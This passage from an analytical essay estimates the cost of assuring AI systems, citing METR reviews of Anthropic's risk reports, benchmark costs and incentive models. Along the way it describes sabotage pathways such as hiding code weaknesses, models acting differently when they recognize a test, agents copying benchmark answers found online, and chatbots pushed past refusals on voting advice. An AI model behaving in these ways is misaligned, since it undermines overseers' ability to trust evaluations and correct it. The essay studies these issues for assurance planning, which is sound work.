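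Anthropic had a similar problem in February. Opus 4.6 did so well on the existing tests of autonomy that the case for ruling out automated R&D rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict of very low risk. The report's section on automated R&D was short partly because it lacked necessary evidence.

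By August, the argument about misalignment had grown to at least 67 pages, compared with 45 for sabotage in February. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from "very low but not negligible" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

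METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR may have missed evidence that the company left out. The internal version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review implies that Anthropic has postponed much of the work. As its models improve, the argument will have to rest less on limited capability and more on evidence about safeguards and alignment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier. Some of the postponed work is research to develop methods that would detect a higher risk, which must exist before anyone can use them to produce evidence, and nobody can predict from a count of hazards how long that research will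 take.

Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous report. A budget based on thresholds therefore depends on where the company sets them and who decides whether a model has reached them.

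### How many hazards there are

The number of hazards, like the number of requirements, depends on how they are grouped. Anthropic cut the risk sections in its reports from four to three without any of the harms disappearing. Its February report divides one of the four risks, sabotage, into eight pathways, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Counting each pathway separately gives 11 hazards instead of four.

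A short list of hazards can also hide a serious problem. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly (93.6%) from male patients. An analyst who listed only "misses kidney failure" would have no particular reason to test women separately, and so could miss a gap that an analyst who listed "misses kidney failure in women" would have found immediately.

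Hazards also depend on context. In another of the guidance's examples, the requirements for a network that screens X-rays for cancer depend on how closely an independent clinician checks its results. Anthropic likewise considers a catastrophic outcome from sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review what they produce, but highly plausible if models routinely do such work with very little oversight. A company that stops reviewing its model's code therefore has more assurance work to do, even though the model is the same.

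### Grouping hazards by their cause

One cause can lead to many hazards, so developers can often cover several with the same evidence. In February, Anthropic devoted 17 pages to the model's capabilities and behavior, four to measures against sabotage in general, and about ten to the eight pathways. Repeating the 21 shared pages for every pathway would have taken 178 pages instead of 31. A ninth pathway would probably have added about a page, if the shared evidence applied to it.

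Finding and fixing universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions, can reduce several kinds of misuse at once. Anthropic also expects that it could use its filters for known weapons against novel ones, so guarding against novel weapons should take less effort than guarding against known ones.

The drawback of grouping hazards is that a weakness in their shared evidence affects all of them. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised a possible weakness of this kind. If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than in ordinary use, which weakens the evidence that it has no dangerous goals. All eight pathways rely on that evidence. Developers who group hazards do less work on each one, but they should use some of the time saved to check the shared evidence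 more thoroughly.

Grouping failures also requires knowing their cause. Engineers can trace two brake failures to the same valve, but they usually can't trace two harmful answers to the same weights. If they group the answers by how similar they look, a fix for one may not work for the other.

### Open-ended lists

A debris detector can do harm in only a few ways because it produces one kind of output. A general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice and operate other software, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Hawkins and colleagues see a milder form of this problem even in components with one job. When a network takes over a complex judgment from a person, they consider it very hard to write a credible set of safety requirements, let alone a complete one.

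Developers can shorten the list of hazards by setting a minimum severity. Anthropic's reports cover only a few catastrophic risks, and the company handles other harms through its usage policy and other teams. This keeps the reports manageable, but any estimate of total assurance effort should include the work on lesser harms.

Setting a minimum severity also doesn't show that the list of catastrophic risks is complete. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the sufficiency of its threat modeling one of the eight main claims in its misalignment argument, and gives it about two pages. Anthropic is right to state this claim openly, since the rest of the argument depends on it, but more tests of known pathways can't support it. Developers would need other evidence, such as searches by independent teams for missing pathways, or records of incidents that fit no known pathway. If those teams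 kept finding new pathways, developers would have good reason to expect the list and the assurance work to keep growing.

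## Counting the tasks of a general-purpose model

The list of hazards for a general-purpose model remains incomplete partly because nobody can list everything people will use it for. Developers of a debris detector choose its task before they train it, but customers use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to write software, ask about symptoms or find a polling place, and they keep finding new uses after release. To estimate assurance effort from the number of tasks, an assessor has to decide which tasks need their own evidence and how much effort each test takes.

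### An operating domain for every use

Engineers keep this problem manageable for aircraft and self-driving cars by stating an operational design domain (ODD). *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general, including models such as GPT-3 and Claude. Anyone deploying such a model in several fields would do a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because the same fault can have different consequences in medicine and in marketing. For each assessment, they would work through five lists and rate every hazard by its probability and severity.

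| List | Examples | Main entries |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Human health, law, finance | 17 |
| People involved | End user, data subject, human reviewer | 8 |
| Route by which harm can arise | Data, interface, software infrastructure | 6 |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language | 19 |
| Assets | Data, money, computing equipment | 7 |

Analysts have to consider every entry, even those that don't look risky. The other four lists have 40 entries in total, so analysts have 40 to consider for one application and 680 for all 17. Checking every combination of one entry from each list would take 108,528 checks. The lists are only a starting point, and "human health" alone could cover tasks from booking appointments to choosing drug doses.

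Khlaaf argues that without an operational design domain (ODD), a general-purpose model has too many applications for a safety evaluation to be tractable. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. By the same logic, assessors should evaluate a model for stated uses rather than wait for a way to evaluate it on every conceivable task.

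An open-ended product has no operational design domain to describe. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) explains that an operating domain rests on people's understanding of how conditions vary and what limits to expect. Nobody has that understanding of uses that customers haven't invented yet. A developer could state a narrow domain, but would then have to keep customers inside it, which would remove much of what they pay for.

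Khlaaf's proposal works better for a company that builds a product on a model than for the model's developer. An airline that uses a model to answer questions about bookings can define the domain, restrict the inputs and test accordingly. This is harder for the developer's own chat app, where people can ask whatever they like.

Developers can at least measure what those questions are. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. This gives a partial operational profile, with little data on rare uses, since 0.01% of 250,000 is only 25 conversations. The profile also changes over time. Anthropic expected the share of election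 questions to rise as voting approached.

### What developers test

Developers mostly test broad kinds of behavior instead of individual uses. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) covers the catastrophic risks the company tracks, cyberattacks, everyday safeguards, and safety when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Topics in the everyday safeguard tests include child safety, mental health, elections and political bias, and the tests use both single requests and longer conversations.

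*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section review, shows that Anthropic used much the same areas for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic presented the model's alignment risk as an update to an earlier assessment, which avoids repeating the whole argument. OpenAI takes some of its safety tests for GPT-6 Astra from difficult requests in real use, and others from people who deliberately try to get harmful answers.

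The best public figures on the effort of running such tests come from academic researchers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Setting up one benchmark could take a person-week, because each had its own software and scoring. The team built a shared system that cut setup time to hours, and ran the tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines because running them one after another would have taken weeks.

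The models made 21,730 attempts at tasks and processed 2.5 billion tokens. This took very little computation compared with training a large model, but it cost about $40,000 ($1.84 per attempt), which is a lot for a university group that wants to repeat the tests on every new model.

### What a test costs

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, broke down the costs for seven of the nine benchmarks, including some later runs.

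| Benchmark | Task | Number of tasks | Median cost per run | Median cost per task | Highest cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Fix problems in real software | 50 | $163 | $3.26 | $32.00 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce research results | 45 | $66 | $1.47 | $11.33 |
| SciCode | Write scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $1.03 | $9.62 |
| Online Mind2Web | Use websites | 300 | $276 | $0.92 | $5.37 |
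| GAIA | Answer questions by searching the web | 165 | $140 | $0.85 | $17.14 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Serve airline customers | 50 | $22 | $0.44 | $3.61 |
| USACO | Solve programming contest problems | 307 | $56 | $0.18 | $0.90 |

The median runs cost a total of $790 for one agent but support only weak claims about failure rates. By the zero-failure rule, completing all 50 software tasks would show with 95% confidence only that an agent fails on fewer than 6% of such tasks. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tasks without a failure and cost about $98,000 at the median price. Testers would also have to write most of those tasks, since running the same 50 tasks 600 times each would reveal little about how the agent performs on other tasks.

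Agent tests cost more than question answering mainly because the model rereads its growing record of the task at every step. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). At those prices, a 500-token question with a 500-token answer costs 2.4 cents.

Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and takes 50 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and its tools return 1,500. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, or 2.55 million in total. The task costs $21.40, about 900 times as much as the question. Doubling the steps to 100 raises the cost to $82.80, almost four times as much. Many providers charge less for text the model has recently read, so actual bills are often much lower.

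Test environments add time and work. Some tests need simulated websites, and others need a second language model to play a customer. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that waiting for the environment took about 34% of the testing time on one agent benchmark and 41% on another. A set of math problems needs no such environment, so running the model takes up nearly all the testing time.

Prices in 2026 still vary widely. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks that involve images, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Robot tasks are also costly, even in simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) tested six models at three levels of reasoning effort. Its 1,800 attempts took about 99,000 calls to the models, or 55 per attempt, and cost $4,936, or $2.74 per attempt.

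A test can become cheaper to run as models become more capable. The same review estimates that, on a set of simulated robot tasks with the objects moved, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 91% of the time at $60 per task, while the newer Opus 5.5 reached 99.2% at $18 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 reached 98.8% at $12. A budget based on last year's price per task could therefore be several times too high, or too low if the next model takes more steps.

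### Whether a few tasks can stand for many

Testing would take much less work if results on some tasks predicted results on the rest, and for average ability they largely do. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in 2024 that one number per model accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores across a set of standard benchmarks, and three numbers for about 97%. A model that does well on science questions usually does well on history and arithmetic too. One would expect this if skills accumulate in a similar order as models grow, as the quantization model suggests.

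A small subset of a benchmark's tasks can also be enough to estimate a model's score on the whole benchmark. Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues showed in 2024 that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, an exam with about 14,000 questions, to within about two percentage points. For agents, *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares 14 ways of choosing tasks in advance on ten benchmarks. Running 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cut the cost of evaluating one model from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points.

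Ndzomga used a simpler rule and kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. If agents solve a task with probability p, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to:

p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 for a task that half of agents solve and about 0.01 for one that 99% solve. The rule removed 44–70% of the tasks and kept the ranking of agents largely intact. It doesn't suit every benchmark. SciCode, for example, had only four tasks in the right range.

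Such averages are predictable even though single tasks are not. Across the eight benchmarks in Ndzomga's study, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was between 0.03 and 0.30. A formula from educational testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the expected correlation between average scores on two separate sets of k tasks when single tasks have a correlation of r:

correlation of averages = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

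If the average correlation between individual tasks (r) is 0.30, an agent's average scores on two sets of 30 tasks have a correlation of 0.93. If r is 0.03, that correlation is only 0.48, and reaching 0.90 takes about 300 tasks per set. A tester can therefore forecast an agent's average score from a modest sample of tasks, but can't use its result on one task to forecast whether it will complete another.

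The forecasts also get worse when the scaffold changes, meaning the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and control logic. When Ndzomga predicted scores for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best subsets still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. But they explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when the earlier agents included every scaffold. The ranking is enough for a company choosing between two models, but a safety case must include how often the chosen model fails, which requires the score.

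### What averages leave out

An assessor who is looking for rare failures can't rely on these shortcuts. Ndzomga's rule drops tasks that nearly every agent completes, since they don't help with ranking. But if a task is dangerous to get wrong, the assessor needs to know whether a model fails on it once in a thousand attempts. In *Evaluating More with Less*, the methods that best estimated success rates were different from those that found failures earliest. The methods that found failures earliest asked a language model to judge how difficult each task would be.

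A small set can also leave out a whole group of tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that testing part of a benchmark can save money while covering the wrong groups. If a tester compares two customer-service agents only on booking changes, the comparison may look settled even though neither agent was tested on refunds.

Some safety results can improve while others worsen, even when a model's general ability improves. On many of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded models from stronger classes released three weeks earlier. The table compares its safety results with those of its predecessor, Opus 5.

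| Test | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Slightly worse, mainly on illegal substances |
| Long conversations about biological weapons | Better |
| Long conversations about surveillance and influence operations | Worse |
| Child safety and mental health | About the same |
| Election integrity | Slightly worse, within the margin of error |
| Even-handedness on political questions | Slightly better |

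No one could have predicted these changes from a single score. Most were small, but an assessor who had tested only conversations about biological weapons would have concluded that the model handled harmful conversations better in general.

A serious weakness on election questions can have little effect on a model's average error rate. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study that collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close US races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If a third of all US conversations about elections on Claude's app contained such an error, they would add only 0.17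 percentage points to the app's overall error rate, because those conversations are 0.51% of the total.

The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A tester who treated voting questions as one task and tested them only in English would have missed the difference.

Scores also don't measure how harmful a failure is. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent gets zero for a task whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card number. They found agents that booked flights with the wrong card. Two agents with the same success rate could therefore need very different safeguards.

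### Testing the model with its setup

Some of these results may depend on the setup as much as on the model. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup. Both results are valid, but a company that uses the model with a different setup can't assume it will get either score.

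Safeguards can change results too. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic gives Fable additional safeguards so that it can offer the model to everyone. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

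When Fable's safeguards intervene, they can pass a request to a different model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that fallback model. Evidence about Fable's weights would not have covered those attacks, so an assessor also has to test the fallback model and the switch to it.

Even a single setting, such as reasoning effort, can affect a model's performance. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 to state that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than the maximum. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so a tester can't cover the lower settings by testing only the highest.

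The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the other cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers changed the model behind an address without notice, so a tester may unknowingly combine results from two models.

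One set of weights with two levels of safeguards, two interfaces and three effort settings has 12 possible setups. At $790 for each run of the seven benchmarks, testing all 12 with one scaffold would cost about $9,500. Testers can skip setups that nobody uses, but to test only one, they need evidence that the differences among the rest don't matter.

The election study shows what such evidence might look like. McQue (2026) reported its findings for NPR in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used Anthropic's developer interface. The nonprofit had compared Claude's answers on that interface with its answers on the web and found them similar. If that comparison was sound, the interface explains little of the error rate. Without the comparison,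 nobody could have known whether the error rate applied to ordinary users.

NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts, some claiming the user was in a hurry, four listed candidates to consider. A test that stopped after the first answer would have given all five a perfect score. Anthropic said it had recently updated its app's default instructions to improve such answers, so the app's behavior can change while the weights stay the same.

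Developers sometimes deliberately test a model in a setup that differs from the product. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. This shows what the model would do if those safeguards failed, but Anthropic needs separate tests to measure how well the safeguards work and how often they block legitimate requests.

### Automated evaluators

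For many tasks, reading the answers takes more human time than any other step, estimated earlier at 500 hours for 30,000 answers. A language model can grade them instead. If it reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 for each answer, grading all 30,000 costs about $720 at Fable 5.2's price, and less with a smaller model.

Grading agents costs more because their records are longer. Kapoor and colleagues' runs total 2.5 billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 to read at Fable 5.2's price, half the cost of the runs. The actual cost would be lower because that total counts text again each time an agent reread it. A judge that examines every step separately costs even more. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites a figure of 10–15% of a company's spending on language models in production as the cost of running its evaluations.

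Automated review can find problems that scores would not show. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 transcripts for listed behaviors, a task that would have taken people months of close reading. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. One scaffold used on the airline benchmark contained test examples, which invalidated results the team had already paid for.

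However, someone then has to check the evaluator. Kapoor and colleagues examined a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which shows how many of the flags were correct. Estimating how many problems the evaluator missed requires transcripts with known failures. By the zero-failure rule, the evaluator must catch all of about 300 known failures to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

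Those 300 failures can be hard to collect. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, finding 300 natural failures requires reviewing about 3 million answers. Testers can write or provoke failures instead, but they have to show that these resemble the natural ones. An evaluator that reliably spots wrong voting dates may be poor at spotting bad medical advice, so each kind of failure needs its own set of failures. The human work therefore depends mainly on the number of kinds of failure and much less on the number of answers. Once testers have the sets, checking a new version of the evaluator takes little more than computing time.

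*When the World Is the Test Suite* finds that the robot benchmarks it reviews rarely or inconsistently report how often the judge is wrong or what the judge can see. A judge may share blind spots with the model it grades, especially if both come from the same company. In that case, checks on the judge need to use failures chosen by people or by an unrelated model.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic used an automated process to examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated conversations and score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

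According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether recognizing a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A 43% rate doesn't mean that 43% of results are wrong, but it makes them harder to apply to ordinary use. Running ten times as many of the same audits would reduce the statistical error but not remove this doubt. To do that, testers would have to build more realistic scenarios or compare the model's behavior when it does and doesn't recognize a test, and both take human work that cheaper grading doesn't replace.

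## What each cost driver implies for the total

A project manager needs one total that covers tests, proofs, hazard analysis and reviews. The following formula combines the quantities that affect it:

total cost = R × [F + Σ (s × n × p)]

The sum Σ has one term for each combination of a hazard and a deployment context.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Number of releases |
| F | Fixed work on the model for each release, whatever its uses, such as requirements, data checks and hazard analysis |
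| s | Share of the evidence for this context that can't come from other contexts (1 for the first context) |
| n | Tests needed for this hazard under the zero-failure rule |
| p | Price per test, including computing and human checking |

Nobody has fitted this formula to past projects, as Boehm did with COCOMO, so its results are only illustrations. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which audits self-improvement in language models, gives some support for the n × p part. It ran 1,163 problems 128 times each at four stages of training, which produced about 600,000 answers for each method tested. Its three main audits cost $1,465. The paper concludes that testers can estimate such a budget in advance from the number of problems, repetitions and stages and the average length of an answer.

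### Charging for parameters

The layer sizes in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) give 13,305 parameters for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, or about 599,000 in total. Suppose each parameter took as much work as a line of Level A code at the fastest published rate, 12 lines a day, and a person works 220 days a year:

599,000 / 12 / 220 ≈ 230 person-years

This is not obviously absurd, since the fly-by-wire software took about 150 person-years. But a driving system assumed to have a billion parameters would take 380,000 person-years, and a trillion-parameter model would take 380 million, or 2.6 million times as much as the fly-by-wire software.

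An impossibly large total could mean that nobody can properly assure such a large model, so it doesn't by itself prove the rate wrong. The lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks replaced is better evidence against the rate. The table took up more than 2 GB, or about 500 million numbers at four bytes each. At the same rate, assuring it would take 190,000 person-years, over 800 times as much as assuring the networks. Yet the table is easier to check than the networks, and testers use it to determine what the networks should output.

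Katz and colleagues add that developers first tried a single network and later switched to 45 to make lookups faster. If assurance effort were estimated per parameter, the estimate would depend on that choice, even though the task stayed the same.

Parameter count can still affect the total in other ways. More active parameters require more computation per test, which raises p. A larger network may need an unfamiliar processor, which adds to F. It may also gain a dangerous ability, which adds a hazard or requires evidence about safeguards. None of these effects adds a fixed number of hours per parameter.

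### Charging for cells, hazards or contexts

The other candidates need assumptions about what to count. The table uses counts from earlier examples where possible.

| Unit | ACAS Xu | Driving system | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 4.5 million (ten ranges for each input, 45 networks) | 10^15 (50 conditions with two settings each) | 109,000 (combinations in Khlaaf's five lists) |
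| Hazards | 10 (properties in the verification benchmark) | 35 (Waymo's groups of conflicts) | 11 (Anthropic's February list, with each sabotage pathway counted separately) |
| Contexts | 1 aircraft type | 14 cities | 1,000 deployers |

Suppose every test takes one minute of someone's time. Each cell gets 300 tests, enough to claim a failure rate below 1%. Each hazard or context gets 30,000, enough to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. The next table gives the resulting effort in person-years.

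| Charge | ACAS Xu | Driving system | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day per 12 parameters | 230 | 380,000 | 380 million |
| 5 hours per cell | 13,000 | 3 trillion | 310 |
| 500 hours per hazard | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 500 hours per context | 0.3 | 4 | 280 |

The cell estimates are the least stable. For ACAS Xu, the estimate would fall from 13,000 person-years to about an hour of computing at 10 billion operations per second, because the lookup tables replace human checking. For the driving system, covering every combination of any four conditions would take about 100 tests, or less than two hours. The trillion-parameter model appears to need far less effort than the car only because Khlaaf's lists are much coarser than the list of driving conditions.

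If every hazard takes the same effort to assure, ACAS Xu and the trillion-parameter model need almost the same total effort. This assumption ignores how severe each hazard is and whether the developer can rule it out with a few capability tests. Assuming equal effort for each deployment context ranks the three systems more plausibly, but it implies that a fifteenth city takes as much work as the first.

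### The combined estimate

The full formula can account for these differences. The estimate below is in dollars and values an hour of work at $90, close to the $91.14 for software developers in a California assessment that Rinehart (2025) reviews in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* The values for fixed work and releases are guesses.

| Input | ACAS Xu | Driving system | Trillion-parameter model |
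|---|---|---|---|
| Releases in a year (R) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed work per release (F) | $2 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Hazards | 10 | 35 | 11 |
| Contexts | 1 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Share not reusable after the first context (s) | – | 10% | 10% |
| Tests per hazard (n) | 3 million | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Price per test (p) | $0.001 | $15 | $5 |
| **Total for the year** | **$2 million** | **$34 million** | **$706 million** |

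An ACAS Xu test is a computer simulation. A driving test takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, and a test of the large model costs $3.50 in computing and takes one minute to check. Because only 10% of the evidence is new in each context after the first, covering all 14 cities costs as much as covering 2.3 from scratch, and covering all 1,000 deployers costs about as much as covering 101.

Fixed work makes up nearly all the cost of ACAS Xu, over half the cost of the driving system and about 6% of the cost of the large model. Better estimates of the fixed work would therefore improve the total most for ACAS Xu, while the large model's budget depends mainly on the tests. The following table shows the effect of changing one of the large model's inputs at a time.

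| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable failure rate | 1 in 100 | $47 million | 1 in a million | $67 billion |
| Contexts | 10 | $53 million | 10,000 | $6.6 billion |
| Price per test | $0.05 | $47 million | $23 | $3.1 billion |
| Share not reusable | 1% | $113 million | 100% | $6.6 billion |
| Active parameters | One-tenth | $286 million | Ten times | $4.9 billion |
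| Hazards | 3 | $222 million | 30 | $1.9 billion |
| Releases | 1 | $176 million | 12 | $2.1 billion |
| Fixed work | $1 million | $670 million | $100 million | $1.1 billion |

The tolerable failure rate has by far the largest effect on the total. It is a decision about acceptable risk and can't be measured from the model. Parameter count also matters, because computing is most of the $5 price and the table assumes that this cost grows in proportion to active parameters. For short questions that people check by hand, computing would cost only a few cents per test, so a model ten times larger would hardly change the total.

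The inputs also affect one another. If the developer serves 10,000 deployers instead of 1,000 but still tolerates the same total number of failures, each deployer's tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of ten. The total then rises to $66 billion instead of $6.6 billion, because the extra deployers increase both the number of claims and the number of tests each claim needs.

Multiplying every cost by the number of releases probably overstates the total. If later releases could reuse the first release's human judgments, the total would fall from $706 million to about $560 million, though such reuse is harder for free-text answers.

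### What each driver rewards

Developers have a reason to reduce any quantity that a regulator or manager charges for. Charging for parameters favors small networks, which saves computing but doesn't make them safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyzed small collision-avoidance networks together with the aircraft's motion and found a safety problem. A developer could also reduce the charge by using a small model that calls outside tools or reasons for longer, but either could add hazards.

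Training-computation thresholds create a similar incentive. A developer could keep the first phase of training under the limit, then add abilities through fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes covering models whose fine-tuning uses more than 15% of the original training computation. It puts the cost of training with 10^26 operations at about $100 million, so 15% would cost about $15 million, which few small organizations could afford. The proposal would close this loophole, but a developer can also add abilities with much less computation, for example by connecting a model to new tools.

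New York has moved away from computation for part of its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The state now defines a "large frontier developer" by annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue roughly indicates how much people use a company's products, so it tracks deployment scope more closely than computation does. However, a company that gives away a powerful model may earn little from it.

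Charging per hazard encourages developers to keep their hazard lists short. A developer can merge two hazards without making either less likely, and a safety team that finds a new one makes its own project more expensive. Managers could reduce this problem by paying for the hazard search out of the fixed budget, so that finding nothing saves no money. Similarly, charging per operating-condition cell encourages developers to define wide cells, which hide differences among the conditions within them.

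If assurance effort scales with the number of deployment contexts, developers have an incentive to release a model narrowly. This can be useful if it leads a developer to start with one hospital or city and gather evidence there. But developers also have an incentive to count very different places as a single context. They can avoid this work altogether by selling the model without approving any particular use and leaving their customers to produce the evidence.

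### One developer, thousands of deployers

In the illustration, the large model's fixed work and first context cost $11.65 million per release. The other 999 deployers need $165,000 of new evidence each, or $165 million together. If each pays for its own evidence, deployers bear 93% of the total. With four releases a year, each would spend $660,000 annually, which a large bank could probably afford but a small clinic could not.

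Sharing evidence could make most of this work unnecessary. If the deployers' unfamiliar conditions fall into only 20 kinds, such as medical questions in Spanish, and deployers with the same kind can use the same tests, the annual total drops from $706 million to about $60 million. Someone still has to show that each deployer belongs to its group. If that takes ten hours per release, the total rises to about $63 million. Costs still grow with the number of deployers, but each additional one adds $900 of work instead of $165,000, unless it brings a new kind of condition.

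Even when central work is cheaper overall, the developer may not do enough of it. Tsoy (2026) examines this problem in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing firms that use its model. The model concerns collecting data to make AI safer, but shared assurance evidence raises the same problem. If the provider collects n examples and a firm collects k of its own, the firm has the equivalent of:

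effective examples = k + n^ρ

The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and describes how well the provider's data transfers to the firm's task. Suppose ρ is 0.5, there are 100 firms, and an example costs everyone the same. The industry does best if the provider collects 2,500 examples, which are worth as much to each firm as 50 of its own. But if the firms pay subscriptions and the provider has half the bargaining power, it collects only 625, which are worth 25 of each firm's own.

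As long as the firms are collecting some data of their own, each one makes up the missing 25 examples. Together they collect 2,500 more examples to replace the 1,875 that the provider left out. The products are equally safe, but the industry collects 625 more examples in total. Tsoy finds that the provider's return grows with the number of firms, so with enough customers the provider may do so much that the firms add nothing. The model excludes catastrophic risks, for which local data would be a poor substitute for central work.

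Rules for deployers alone can make the problem worse. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyze a game in which a developer first invests in safety and a deployer then adds to it. Suppose each earns $1 per unit of final safety and pays, in dollars, the square of its own contribution. Without rules, each adds 0.5 units, so final safety is 1 unit and each makes a profit of $0.75.

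Now suppose a regulator requires deployers to reach a safety level of 0.9. The developer can then choose to do no safety work, because the deployer will do it all and still make a small profit. The rule lowers safety from 1 to 0.9, raises the developer's profit to $0.90 and cuts the deployer's to $0.09.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
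|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Deployer must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0.90 | $0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6, deployer 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | $0.84 | $0.84 |

Requirements on both can leave both better off, because each knows that the other will contribute. Tsoy's model, which uses different costs and includes competition between firms, doesn't show this backfiring effect. The result therefore suggests that weak rules for deployers can reduce safety, but doesn't establish that they usually do.

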